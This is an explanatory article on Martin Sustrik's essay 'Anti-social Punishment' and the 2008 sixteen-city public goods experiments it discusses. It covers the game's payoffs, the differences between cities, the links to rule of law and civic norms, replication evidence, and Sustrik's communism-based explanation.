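# Martin Sustrik's essay "Anti-social Punishment" and the experiments behind it

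## The essay and the experiment it describes

*Anti-social Punishment* is an essay by Martin Sustrik, a Slovak writer who lives in Zurich, about people who pay to hurt those who help them. He posted it on 27 September 2018 on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and decision-making, as a cross-post from his blog, 250bpm.com. The essay begins with a caricature popular among the Slovak intellectual elite, in which the average Slovak sits in a village pub drinking borovička, a juniper spirit, complains about everything, does nothing to improve it, and throws dirt at anyone who tries. Sustrik had always thought this silly, because even a selfish person would have no reason to stop others from improving his life for free. He began to doubt this objection because of a 2008 experiment in which students in some cities paid to hurt people who were helping them. No Slovak city took part, but Sustrik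 thought he recognised the behaviour, and he ends with an explanation drawn from life under communism.

The forum's moderators curated the essay, meaning they selected it for a wider readership. In January 2020 it came seventh of 75 posts, and third among those not about AI, in the vote of the first LessWrong Review, the forum's yearly reassessment of older posts. According to *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020), only 59 of 430 eligible members voted, and the ranking is accurate to within about ten places. The essay then opened *Coordination*, one of the five small volumes of the forum's 2020 book, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. The computer scientist William Gasarch gave it two sentences in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022) and thought the results "seem to really tell us something". Later writers on the forum have used the concept of anti-social punishment. For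 example, it appears in an appendix on spite in humans in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023).

### The rules of the game

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the experiment and reported it in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). They used the public goods game, a laboratory model of situations such as paying taxes or working in a team, where the group gains if everyone contributes but each member gains by holding back. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool, without seeing what the others do. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pool, regardless of who put it there. *Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010) describes the same rule as the experimenter multiplying the pool by 1.6 and dividing it equally.

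If a player contributes *g* tokens and the whole pool, including those, comes to *G*, the player earns

*earnings* = 20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*

A player who puts a token in the pool therefore gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the other three do. The group as a whole receives 1.6 tokens, a gain of 0.6. The table covers every case in which each player contributes either everything (a cooperator) or nothing (a free-rider).

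| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four cooperate and 20 if all four free ride. But a cooperator who switches to free riding gains 12 tokens in that round, however many of the others cooperate. For example, if one player free rides while the other three cooperate, the free-rider gets 44 tokens and the others get 24 each.

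The other version of the game adds punishment. After each round, players see how much each of the others contributed and can pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each deduction point costs one token and takes three from its target, and a player can assign up to ten points to each of the others. Everyone chooses at the same time, and nobody learns who punished them.

Suppose the three cooperators each spend 3 tokens on punishing the free-rider, who has 44. Their nine points take away 27 tokens, so the free-rider ends the round with 17 and the cooperators with 21 each. Contributing would have earned the free-rider 32. Free riding earns 12 tokens more than cooperating, so five points from the group, which take away 15 tokens, would have been enough to make it a losing choice. However, the punishers get nothing back in that round, and each would do best to leave the expense to the other two. In tokens,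 punishing makes sense only if it changes later rounds. If the free-rider starts to contribute all 20 tokens, each of the others gains 8 tokens per round, which soon covers the 3 tokens each spent.

The rules also let a free-rider punish a cooperator at the same rate. If the free-rider with 44 tokens spends 3 of them to punish a cooperator, the free-rider drops to 41 tokens and the cooperator drops from 24 to 15. If the cooperator responds by keeping everything in the next round, the free-rider loses another 8 tokens. This is roughly the position of the man in the pub, and it is hard to see why someone who cares only about their own tokens would punish a cooperator.

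Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed as much as the punisher or more. When the target contributed less, they call it punishment of free riding, and Sustrik calls it pro-social punishment. Because the definition compares the target only with the punisher, a player who gave 5 and punishes another who gave 5 is punishing antisocially, even if the other two group members gave 18 and the target is a free-rider by the group's standards. The category is therefore wider than the hostility to do-gooders that interested Sustrik. In most cities, antisocial punishment was lighter the more its target had contributed.

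The result probably doesn't depend much on this choice of definition. The *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* replots the city data using "perverse" punishment, economists' term for the punishment of a group's high contributors. Most cities stay in about the same place, though the relation with contributions is somewhat tighter under the original definition. Other researchers can run such checks because the team put its data online, as *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies* (2017). In *Who punishes?*, Talbot Andrews (2024) went back to the same experiments and kept the original definition.

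### What happened in the 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran both versions of the game, for real money, with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were close in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds, and usually did not know each other. The researchers wanted the groups from each city to be as alike as possible apart from the society they came from. So the results describe students, who may not behave like other people in their countries.

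Each group of four stayed together for 20 rounds, ten without punishment and then ten with it. Gächter and colleagues count 280 groups, spread very unevenly across the cities. Samara, in Russia, supplied 152 students, or 38 groups, while Melbourne supplied ten groups and Athens and Dnipropetrovsk 11 each. Players in the same group react to one another, so each group counts as one independent observation, and some city averages are based on rather few observations.

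Students always played the game without punishment first. In principle this muddles the comparison, because by the time they could punish they had also had ten rounds of practice. The averages in CORE Econ's *Collecting and analysing data from experiments*, a textbook project built on the study's data, ease this concern somewhat, since the decline in the first game seems not to have carried over into the second on average. Across the 16 cities, mean contributions without punishment fell from 10.6 tokens in the first round to 4.4 in the tenth. They returned to 10.6 when the second game began, then rose and settled at around 13.

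The cities varied widely around that average. The table shows mean contributions in seven of them, out of 20 tokens, over all ten rounds of each game.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
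| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The gap between the most and the least cooperative city was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. With punishment, students in Boston contributed about three times as much as students in Athens. The cities that did badly with punishment had not necessarily done badly without it. Before punishment became possible, Copenhagen had the highest contributions of the 16 cities, followed by Dnipropetrovsk and Minsk, and Melbourne had the lowest. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, so the later difference between the two cities was not due to a general unwillingness to contribute among Muscat's students.

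Average contributions also make the punishment game look better than it was, because they leave out the tokens lost to punishment. Before any deductions, a player's average earnings are 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. In Boston that comes to 25.6 tokens per round without punishment and 30.8 with it, so punishment could destroy up to 5.2 tokens per player per round before students there were worse off. In Athens it comes to 23.8 and 23.4, so students there were worse off with punishment even before deductions. Each deduction point destroys four tokens (one from the punisher and three from the target), while each extra token contributed creates only 0.6, so a point has to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens for the group to break even.

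Antisocial punishment occurred in every city, but the amount varied greatly. From most to least, the cities were Muscat, Athens, Riyadh, Samara, Minsk, Istanbul, Seoul, Dnipropetrovsk, Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich, Chengdu, St. Gallen, Nottingham, Melbourne and Boston. In some of the cities near the top, students punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free-riders. Punishment of free-riders varied much less, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant (p = 0.059).

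Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the punishment game. The rank correlation is −0.90, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. This is a very strong relation for 16 data points. It does not show how much of the shortfall in contributions antisocial punishment caused, but some of the study's other results are relevant to that question.

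In all but one city, students who had given less than their group's average and then lost tokens to punishment gave more in the next round, although the increase was statistically significant in only 11 cities. The increase was much smaller where antisocial punishment was common (rank correlation −0.87). Herrmann and colleagues suggest that low contributors have less reason to give more if higher contributions are punished too. They add that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed of being punished.

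The team also compared individual groups, holding constant how much each group gave in the first round and how heavily it punished free-riders. One extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per player in the remaining nine rounds. The figure fell to 1.3 when they allowed for differences between cities, so the pattern also holds among groups in the same city. This is evidence against it merely reflecting some other difference between, say, Greece and the United States. But the fines and contributions come from the same rounds, so each could have influenced the other.

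But part of the gap was there before anyone had punished anyone. The cities that went on to spend most on antisocial punishment already gave less in the first round of the punishment game (rank correlation −0.78). A LessWrong reader who read values off the published charts looked at the seven cities whose contributions stayed flat, and found that their average contributions were almost unrelated to the amount of antisocial punishment but tracked first-round contributions almost perfectly. Seven points read by eye are weak evidence, but they are consistent with students in these cities staying wherever they began. Antisocial punishment may have done more to keep contributions from rising than to lower them.

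### Where the essay departs from the article

Sustrik describes the rules correctly, and he is right that the cities differed far more in antisocial punishment than in the punishment of free-riders. But he writes that punishment had "no effect" on contributions in seven cities (Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens), while Herrmann and colleagues report no significant change in five.

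The two counts appear to be based on different comparisons. Sustrik's evidence is that contributions in the seven cities stayed more or less level throughout the punishment game, and the researchers agree that this happened in about half of their pools. Their own count of five comes from comparing the games with and without punishment. The article's main text does not name the five, but average contributions changed least in Muscat, Dnipropetrovsk, Athens, Riyadh (7.6 to 6.9) and Istanbul (5.4 to 7.1). Punishment probably helped in Minsk, where the average rose from 10.5 to 12.9, and in Samara, where it rose from 9.7 to 11.7.

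A reader raised essentially this objection in a comment on the essay, arguing that contributions in the seven cities may not have risen with punishment, but they did not fall as they did without it. The round-by-round figures from CORE Econ support the reader's point for Minsk. Without punishment, students' average contribution there fell from 12.8 tokens in the first round to 6.9 in the last. With punishment, it held roughly steady and averaged 12.9. Even in Dnipropetrovsk, where the two ten-round averages are almost the same, contributions without punishment had fallen to 8.7 by the end, below the average of 10.9 with it. A longer game might well have shown a benefit from punishment in both cities.

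The objection is weaker for Athens and Riyadh, where students contributed less on average when they could punish than when they could not, and also paid for the fines. Sustrik's stronger statement, that the punishment of cooperators cancelled out the good done by punishing free-riders, fairly describes the averages in those two cities but goes too far as a description of all seven.

His regional summary also needs correcting. Sustrik writes that antisocial punishment was almost non-existent in the West and common in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Greece, but he leaves out East Asia, where the study had two cities. Seoul ranks seventh for antisocial punishment, one place above Dnipropetrovsk, yet its students contributed 14.7 tokens on average in the punishment game, more than those in Bonn or Melbourne. Chengdu ranks below Copenhagen, Bonn and Zurich, so a simple division between the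 West and the rest would misplace it. Herrmann and colleagues instead related antisocial punishment to country scores for the rule of law and for norms of civic cooperation.

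## Rule of law, civic norms and trust: how firm is the link?

Sustrik's *Anti-social Punishment* quotes the researchers' finding that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The finding matters to the essay because Sustrik's own explanation concerns life under a state whose rules people thought unfair. But there is much less evidence for the researchers' finding than for the differences between the cities.

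### How the researchers measured the link

The score for norms of civic cooperation comes from the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of residents in many countries answer the same questions. Respondents rate how justifiable tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are on a ten-point scale, and a country scores higher the more its residents condemn them. The countries in the experiment ranged from 6.91 to 9.79, nearly the full range of the 81 countries with data. The World Bank's rule of law indicator combines many measures of people's confidence in contracts, the police and the courts, and of the likelihood of crime and violence. On its scale from −2.5 to 2.5, the same countries ranged from −1.23 to 1.96.

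Herrmann and colleagues had reason to expect each score to matter. Tax evasion and fare dodging are real-world public goods problems, so people who condemn them should be more willing to punish free-riders and less willing to punish cooperators. Where people think the courts and police are fair and effective, they tend to avoid private revenge.

The researchers used regression to estimate how the deduction points each player assigned to each of the others varied with the two country scores. They controlled for the contributions of everyone in the group, the round, and the students' social backgrounds. They analysed antisocial punishment and the punishment of free-riders separately. The table shows the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

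| Type of punishment and country score | Score entered alone | Both scores entered |
|---|---|---|
| Of free-riders: civic norms | +0.410 (0.154) | +0.371 (0.155) |
| Of free-riders: rule of law | +0.164 (0.111) | +0.067 (0.110) |
| Antisocial: civic norms | −1.093 (0.326) | −0.740 (0.371) |
| Antisocial: rule of law | −0.641 (0.221) | −0.618 (0.254) |

When both scores are in the model, a higher score on either goes with less antisocial punishment, and both relations are significant at the 5% level. Students punished free-riders more heavily where civic norms were stronger, but the rule of law had no significant relation with the punishment of free-riders. So students from countries with weak courts tended to punish players who weren't free-riding more, but there is no good evidence that they went easier on free-riders.

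The coefficients measure changes in an underlying inclination to punish, and the changes in actual deduction points are smaller. The researchers estimated this inclination with a Tobit model because most decisions were to assign no points, and nobody could assign fewer than none. In the model, the inclination becomes visible only when it rises above zero. It changes by −0.740 for each point on the civic scale. Moving from the lowest to the highest civic score in the sample lowers it by about 2.1, and the same move on the rule of law indicator lowers it by about 2.0. The unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 5.6, so a country's scores are a poor guide to what any one student will do.

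Herrmann and colleagues concluded that formal law and informal sanctions are complements. In their view, people's willingness to punish one another does more good where the state's own enforcement works, because less of the punishment falls on cooperators. Some scholars of social capital argue the opposite, that informal sanctions among neighbours or colleagues replace courts and police where these work badly. The results fit Herrmann and colleagues' conclusion, but the experiment contained no courts and did not vary the quality of the law, so the conclusion depends entirely on the comparison between countries.

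### Sixteen cities in fifteen countries

The regression of antisocial punishment on both scores uses 19,850 decisions, but the experiments covered only 16 pools in 15 countries, since Zurich and St. Gallen are both Swiss. The rule of law indicator has one value per country, so it has only 15 values. The civic score probably has only 14, because the regressions that include it leave out about as many decisions as one pool would supply. The missing pool is most likely Muscat, the city with the most antisocial punishment.

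A standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and it depends on the number of independent observations. The researchers treated each playing group as independent. That is reasonable for testing whether students in Athens punished differently from students in Boston, but it overstates the evidence on whether the rule of law explains the difference. All 11 groups in Athens have the same rule-of-law score, the one for Greece. They also share everything else about that university and those sessions, such as the translation of the instructions and the people who ran them. If any of this made the students more punitive, the regression counts it as 11 pieces of evidence about the rule of law instead of one, and the same problem applies to Samara's 38 groups.

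Standard errors that treated each country as one unit would probably be larger. The result for civic norms would no longer be significant at the 5% level if its standard error were about 2% larger. The result for the rule of law would remain significant until its standard error grew by about a quarter.

Even 15 may overstate the number of independent cases. Samara, Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk are in neighbouring countries that were part of the Soviet Union. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, point out that the behaviour clusters by region and is closely related to national income. They also ask whether antisocial habits might weaken the rule of law, or whether some third factor causes both.

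*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, gives scores on several traits for every country in the 2008 study except Oman. As a rough check on these rival explanations, the table compares those scores with the ranking of the remaining 15 cities by antisocial punishment.

| Country trait | Rank correlation with antisocial punishment |
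|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.59 |
| Income per person | −0.53 |
| Norms of civic cooperation | −0.53 |
| Trust in strangers | −0.37 |

With 15 cities, a correlation has to be about 0.52 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Some of the scores are from a few years after the experiment, and the comparison leaves out the controls in the original regressions. Still, income correlates with antisocial punishment about as strongly as civic norms do. Herrmann and colleagues report that a standard measure of individualism and various other national traits were also strongly related to antisocial punishment. The sample has too few countries to show which of these overlapping traits matters.

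In a commentary on the study, the economist Herbert Gintis favoured democracy as the explanation. The science journalist Ed Yong (2008), in *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, reports Gintis's observation that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also rank highly for civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. Authoritarian societies tended to have more of it. Yong thought this too simple because China does poorly on all these measures, yet students in Chengdu rarely punished cooperators. Athens is an exception in the other direction, since only Muscat had more antisocial punishment even though Greece scored 7.96 out of 10 on the 2010 democracy index, close to the 8.18 of the United States.

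It is also uncertain whether low cooperation causes antisocial punishment or results from it. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how many of the other players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game similar to the public goods game. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the reverse of the pattern across countries. This suggests that low cooperation in places like Athens is more likely to be a result of antisocial punishment than its cause, though people may behave differently in pairs than in groups of four.

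### Trust in the state and trust in strangers

A reader commenting on Sustrik's essay had seen mounds of rubbish in the streets of Baghdad and spotless homes behind them, and concluded that people there felt obligations to their family and tribe but not to their neighbourhood. Sustrik replied that the civic measure looks more like a measure of "trust in the state". He has a point, because the victim in all three survey questions is usually a public body. But the questions are about whether cheating is justified, and someone can distrust the government and still condemn fare dodgers. A low score could reflect contempt for the state or indifference to fellow citizens, and each would suggest a different explanation of the experiment's results.

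The World Values Survey measures trust in strangers by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. Across the societies in the meta-analysis, the correlation between trust and the strength of civic norms is 0.37, which is not statistically significant. Turkey, for example, has the strongest civic norms of these societies but the lowest trust.

Balliet and Van Lange wanted to know whether punishment works better in high-trust or low-trust societies. It might help most where people expect others to contribute only under threat, or where people already count on one another to contribute and feel guilty when fined for holding back. The researchers gathered 83 comparisons of games with and without punishment, covering 7,361 participants in 18 societies. On average, the option to punish raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction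 for studies that probably went unpublished because they found no effect.

Punishment raised contributions more in high-trust societies. Trust alone accounted for 11% of the variation between studies, and the relation persisted when the researchers controlled for the design of the game, national income and democracy. When they added civic norms, the standardised coefficients were almost equal, at 0.23 for trust (p = 0.035) and 0.24 for civic norms (p = 0.073).

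The analysis supports the 2008 findings less than it appears to. Fifteen of its 83 comparisons are the 2008 pools themselves, and these are the only data for ten of the 18 societies. It also treats several studies from one country as separate evidence about that country's trust. And it measures how much punishment raised contributions, which antisocial punishment may affect, rather than antisocial punishment itself.

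Trust also doesn't explain some striking contrasts between the cities. The United States, Britain, Russia and Ukraine all have trust scores between 56 and 61, compared with 9 for Turkey and 166 for Denmark. Yet in the 2008 experiment, punishment raised contributions by 1.36 standard deviations in Boston and 1.38 in Nottingham, but by 0.39 in Samara and 0.08 in Dnipropetrovsk. Saudi Arabia has one of the highest trust scores, and punishment did not raise contributions in Riyadh.

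### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

One of the readers who nominated the essay for the LessWrong Review did so mainly because they hoped someone would independently check the study for the usual problems that keep findings from replicating. The reader was somewhat reassured that the result had surprised the researchers, since this made wishful thinking less likely. In his own contribution to the review, Sustrik wrote that he still found the phenomenon interesting but knew of no attempt to replicate it or study it further. Several relevant studies existed by then, but none had repeated the whole design.

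Gächter and Herrmann, two members of the original team, published results from Switzerland and Russia in 2009, using groups of three who played only once. According to Balliet and Van Lange, punishment raised contributions by about 0.3 standard deviations in both Swiss samples (243 people in all) and had no detectable effect in the two Russian samples of 180. *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2011) reports tests of 566 younger and older people in urban and rural Russia. Participants punished contributors in all four pools, and punishment did not increase cooperation. The 2008 study tested only students, whereas here the pattern also appeared among older and rural people. But everyone in the study lived in the same country, so it cannot show whether the rule of law was the reason.

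Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found something similar in southern Europe, which they chose for its history of high antisocial punishment. They confirmed that such punishment damaged cooperation in a standard public goods game. In a second version, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, participants punished one another less, and punishment substantially raised contributions and left participants better off. The harm therefore depends on the structure of the task as well as on the society.

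*When is punishment harmful to cooperation?* (2018), by Tingting Fu and Louis Putterman, reanalyzes the original data using a measure of "perverse" punishment, which has a correlation of 0.93 with the original measure across the 16 cities. Its appendix also shows that when someone punished a low contributor, the punisher had given more than the target about 90% of the time in the more cooperative pools and about 75% of the time in the less cooperative ones.

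Andrews published her 2024 paper as a replication, but it too reanalyses the 2008 data. In most cities, each extra token a player contributed reduced the punishment they received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. There was no significant relation in Riyadh and Muscat, and people who gave more did not receive more punishment in any city. The behaviour therefore looks less like targeting of generous players and more like punishment with little regard for what the target had done. The paper does not test the country scores, and a reanalysis cannot show whether new students in the same cities would behave the same way.

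The most direct challenge to the 2008 pattern comes from a study reported in 2021, which used one-shot public goods games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Cooperation was higher in the United States and Britain, as the earlier results would suggest, but peer punishment was similar in all four countries. Differences in what participants expected others to contribute explained most of the gap in cooperation, which fits the low first-round contributions in many of the 2008 cities. However, a one-shot game cannot show how punishment builds up over ten rounds, and four countries is a smaller sample than the already small 15 in the 2008 study.

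Ten rounds may be too few for four people to learn how the others respond, as a LessWrong reader argued. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in Britain in 2008 with groups of three. According to Balliet and Van Lange's figures, punishment raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations over ten rounds and by 1.95 over 50. The benefits of punishment evidently take time to appear, so short games understate them. But British students rarely punish cooperators. In Athens or Riyadh, 40 more rounds might have given students time to settle on cooperation, or might only have given them more opportunities to punish cooperators.

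No full replication of the 16-city design has come to light. The nearest thing may be "The Complementarity of Good Institutions and Voluntary Cooperation", a study by Gächter, Jonathan Schulz and Christian Thöni with evidence from 43 societies. CeDEx, the Nottingham research centre where Gächter works, lists it as work in progress on its web page *Cultural and Societal Background*. That many societies would allow a much better test of whether institutions matter separately from wealth, although the title mentions cooperation and not punishment. The same page lists a paper by Gächter and others on the "detrimental effects" of peer punishment in Japan, a rich country with a strong rule of law. If students there punish cooperators heavily, Japan will be a serious exception to the link Sustrik quoted.

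## Sustrik's explanation: unfair enforcement and life under communism

Even a firm link with the rule of law would not explain why a student pays to take tokens from someone whose contribution has just benefited him. In *Anti-social Punishment*, Sustrik tries to explain the motive, drawing on what he knows of a formerly communist country.

### From revenge to the informer

Sustrik begins with a suggestion from Herrmann and colleagues. A free-rider who has lost tokens to punishment wants to retaliate but cannot see who was responsible. The free-rider can see what everyone contributed, and high contributors are the most likely to punish low ones, so he guesses that the cooperators did it and punishes them. Fu and Putterman's reanalysis suggests that this guess is usually right, but a cooperator who has never punished anyone may still be punished for what another player did.

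Sustrik accepts this as part of the answer and adds that people are angry partly because the punishment feels unjust. When he arrived in Caracas, he bought a coffee from a street vendor, then carried the empty plastic cup for hours looking for a bin. He found none and threw it on one of the heaps of rubbish along the walls. He would have yelled at anyone who told him off, which he counts as counter-punishment. Everyone else was littering too, and without bins he had no way to behave properly. He thinks a local might have been even angrier after living among the rubbish all along.

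Only part of this applies in the laboratory. Nothing in the public goods game corresponds to the missing bins, because every player has 20 tokens and can contribute them all. But a player can feel singled out. The average contribution in Athens was 5.7 tokens in the punishment game, so a student there who lost tokens for giving 5 had given nearly the average amount. In Boston, where the average was 18, the same student would have had much less reason to complain. Such resentment may be one reason fines did so little to raise low contributions in some cities.

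In Eastern Europe under communism, Sustrik writes, the state had taken over all common causes, and any gains from contributing to them disappeared into the bureaucracy. People felt justified in taking things back, and had a saying that anyone who didn't steal from common property was stealing from their own family. The law treated theft from the state as a separate and very serious crime, for which people could get ten years in prison. So anyone who reported a thief exposed a neighbour to a harsh penalty for something many people did and few thought wrong. Others saw this as a betrayal and often ostracised the informer. Sustrik lists five insulting Slovak words for such a person, and recalls that when he moved to Switzerland, many of his friends said they had heard the Swiss would rat on him at any opportunity.

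In the essay's terms, reporting the thief is pro-social punishment and shunning the informer is antisocial punishment. The shunning goes further than revenge, because people may shun an informer who never harmed them personally. If a community regards enforcement as betrayal, its members may punish enforcers on principle, and their children may pick up the attitude without having lived under the regime for long. The explanation depends on children picking it up, since the undergraduates in Samara, Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk would mostly have been children when the Soviet Union collapsed.

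### Testing the argument on the 2008 data

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether players who lost more to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, holding constant what the punisher and the target had contributed. Across all 16 participant pools combined, the effect was positive and highly significant. In separate analyses of each pool, it was highly significant (p < 0.01) in only seven and weakly significant in two. The estimate was positive but not significant in another six pools, and negative but not significant in the last.

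The evidence for the revenge hypothesis is stronger than seven out of 16 suggests. Some pools had only ten or 11 groups, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. If revenge played no part, and each pool's estimate were equally likely to fall on either side of zero, 15 or more of the 16 estimates would be positive only about once in 3,900 tries. However, some groups may be more quarrelsome than others throughout the experiment. Their members would both receive and hand out more punishment in every round, which could look like revenge. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that revenge is a likely explanation in most pools, though probably not the only one.

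Revenge cannot explain the low first-round contributions in the cities where people later punished cooperators most, because nobody had yet punished anyone. Those low contributions may still have led to more revenge later, by giving punishers more targets and so leaving more people with a grudge. Single-round games are a better test of the revenge explanation, because there is no earlier punishment to avenge. In *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation*, Gächter and Herrmann report large cultural differences in antisocial punishment even in single-round games, which they ran in Russia and Switzerland. A free-rider in such a game might still punish cooperators because he expects them to punish him.

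If people in formerly communist countries regard punishing a free-rider as a betrayal, like informing on someone, they should do less of it. But the cities differed far less in how they punished free-riders than in how they punished cooperators.

An experiment in Prague raises the same difficulty for individuals. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) had 118 people, mostly students, play in groups of twelve. They classed 25 players as malicious because they punished some people more heavily than others who had given less, and also punished people who had given more than the median. Over six rounds, these 25 had 150 opportunities to punish. They punished only low contributors in 56, and both high and low contributors in another 42. People with a strict taboo against punishing free-riders would be unlikely to punish them so often.

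### Why punish someone who merely cooperates?

In the comments, a LessWrong reader raised the main objection, which is that Sustrik's argument explains why people would punish the punishers but not why they punished cooperators. In the Caracas story, punishing a cooperator would mean yelling at a passer-by who was quietly carrying her own cup home. Under the revenge hypothesis, players punish cooperators because they suspect that any cooperator may have punished them. This answers the objection, but only for players who have already lost tokens.

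Sustrik answered with a different example, asking the reader to imagine living in the Soviet Union with a father in the Gulag, a mother whom the authorities had thrown out of academia and sent to plough virgin land, and the secret police at the door. This person meets a Stakhanovite, a worker celebrated for exceeding the state's production targets, who has just fulfilled the plan to 200%. The Stakhanovite is clearly a cooperator, and others could benefit from what he produces, yet the person feels an urge to punch him. Sustrik admitted that he did not fully understand the mechanism, but he suggested that people who assume authority is malevolent will try to oppose it. A student with this attitude might see the experiment as the scientists' game and punish cooperators to disrupt it.

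Another reader reasoned that people who see the authorities as enemies, and cooperators as siding with the authorities, will see cooperators as enemies too. If so, people who distrust authority more should punish cooperators more. The link between antisocial punishment and the rule of law fits this prediction, but a proper test would have to measure how much each player distrusts authority.

The reply meets the objection but changes the argument, because cooperators now become targets for complying, whether or not they enforce anything. It also fits the game's payoffs badly. The Stakhanovite works for the state, while the pool in the experiment goes back to the players at the researchers' expense. Each token contributed costs the researchers an extra 0.6 tokens, and each deduction point saves them four. A student who wanted to get the better of the researchers would therefore contribute everything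 and punish nobody. An angry student may not work this out, but then the behaviour is a reflex brought in from outside the experiment, not a way of beating the game.

A reader with experience of Slovakia gave a nearly opposite account. Under communism, he argued, the state and the party were the official sources of everything good, so private altruism competed with them. It was futile at best, and at worst it implied that the system had failed to provide something. Sooner or later the state would punish the altruist and look for accomplices. Denouncing the altruist beforehand showed loyalty and might keep the accuser out of jail. He thinks this habit has outlasted the regime.

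Sustrik noticed that the two accounts were "almost exactly opposite". In his own, participants treat the experiment as a state enterprise and punish cooperators to disable its means of coercion. In the reader's, they treat it as a private good deed and punish cooperators to show that they side with the state. He wondered what experiment could distinguish the two accounts, and thought it might have to trick participants into believing they could form a coalition against the researchers.

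The reader answered that he had been thinking of a few people he knew, not the experiment. They supported Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's nationalist prime minister for much of the 1990s, and thought that anyone who helped people outside their own family was either an idiot or part of a foreign conspiracy. The reader would rather ask such people what they hate about famous do-gooders and look for common themes in their answers.

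A simpler experiment might be enough, in which researchers told some groups that a ministry was running the game and others that a few students had organised it privately. Sustrik's account predicts more punishment of cooperators in the ministry's game, while the loyalty account predicts more in the students' game. The loyalty account explains the 2008 results less easily, because nobody learned who had punished whom. Without an audience for a show of loyalty, it has to assume that people punished cooperators purely out of habit.

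### Communism and the ranking of cities

Neither account can fully explain antisocial punishment if it depends on communism. Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, which have never been under communist rule, all had more antisocial punishment than the three former Soviet cities. Students in Chengdu rarely punished cooperators, although the Communist Party has governed China since 1949.

Sustrik does not claim that communism is the only cause, and when the forum's moderators curated the essay they noted that the mechanism might differ between regions. A more general form of his argument might also hold, in which anti-social punishment depends on whether people think that the authorities enforce fair rules and that common efforts benefit those who make them. Greeks or Omanis might doubt both without any experience of communism. But this version adds a motive to the rule-of-law explanation without adding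 evidence for it, and it has the same weakness of relying on a comparison between 15 countries.

Some evidence from Russia supports Sustrik's explanation. A reader from Samara recognised the behaviour and said that people there usually treat altruists as idiots for taking from their own families to feed some commonwealth, which is close to the saying Sustrik quotes. Gächter and Herrmann found that both young and mature Russians punished contributors. This is consistent with parents passing on an attitude formed under communism, but also with an attitude that is older than communism or unrelated to it.

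### The prediction about Slovakia

Sustrik's one testable prediction was that Slovakia would very likely have results similar to those of Ukraine, Russia or Belarus. No public goods experiment with punishment is known to have been run in Slovakia. The closest evidence comes from the Czech Republic, which formed one state with Slovakia under communism, and from a different game played in Slovakia.

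Berná and Špalek (2013), in *The decentralization of punishments in experiments with public goods*, tested 96 students in Brno. The students played in groups of four whose members changed every round, and they could punish one another after seeing the contributions. In three of the four versions of the game, they then learned who had punished them, who had punished the others, or both, depending on the version, and got a second chance to punish.

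In the two versions where players learned who had punished them, students punished others more the further those players' contributions were from the group average, whether above or below it. The researchers remarked that the players seemed to punish anything that was not average. However, the effect for high contributors was very small. Giving 10 tokens more than the average brought an extra 0.06 to 0.09 deduction points from each of the other players, while giving 10 tokens less brought an extra 0.33 to 0.48. When players could not learn who had punished them, as in the 2008 study, giving more than the average brought no extra punishment.

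The Brno results support the idea that visible enforcers provoke retaliation. When players learned who had punished them, but nothing about other punishments, the more they had lost to a player, the more they punished that player in return. Average contributions were 5.5 tokens, compared with 10.5 when players had only one chance to punish. But Berná and Špalek were replicating an earlier experiment by Denant-Boèmont and colleagues, which had found a similar drop, from 15.5 to 7.2, so the reaction is not peculiar to Czech students.

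In Prague, too, people usually punished those who gave little. Among the top quarter of contributors, however, Kuběna and colleagues found that the most generous received the most punishment. The highest contributors in a round received 0.31 penalty marks on average, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. Still, punishment nearly doubled average contributions, from 6.1 to 11.9 out of 20. That increase looks more like the results from Bonn or Seoul than those from Minsk or Samara, although the larger groups and different payoffs make any comparison rough. Kuběna and colleagues could not rule out blind revenge as the motive.

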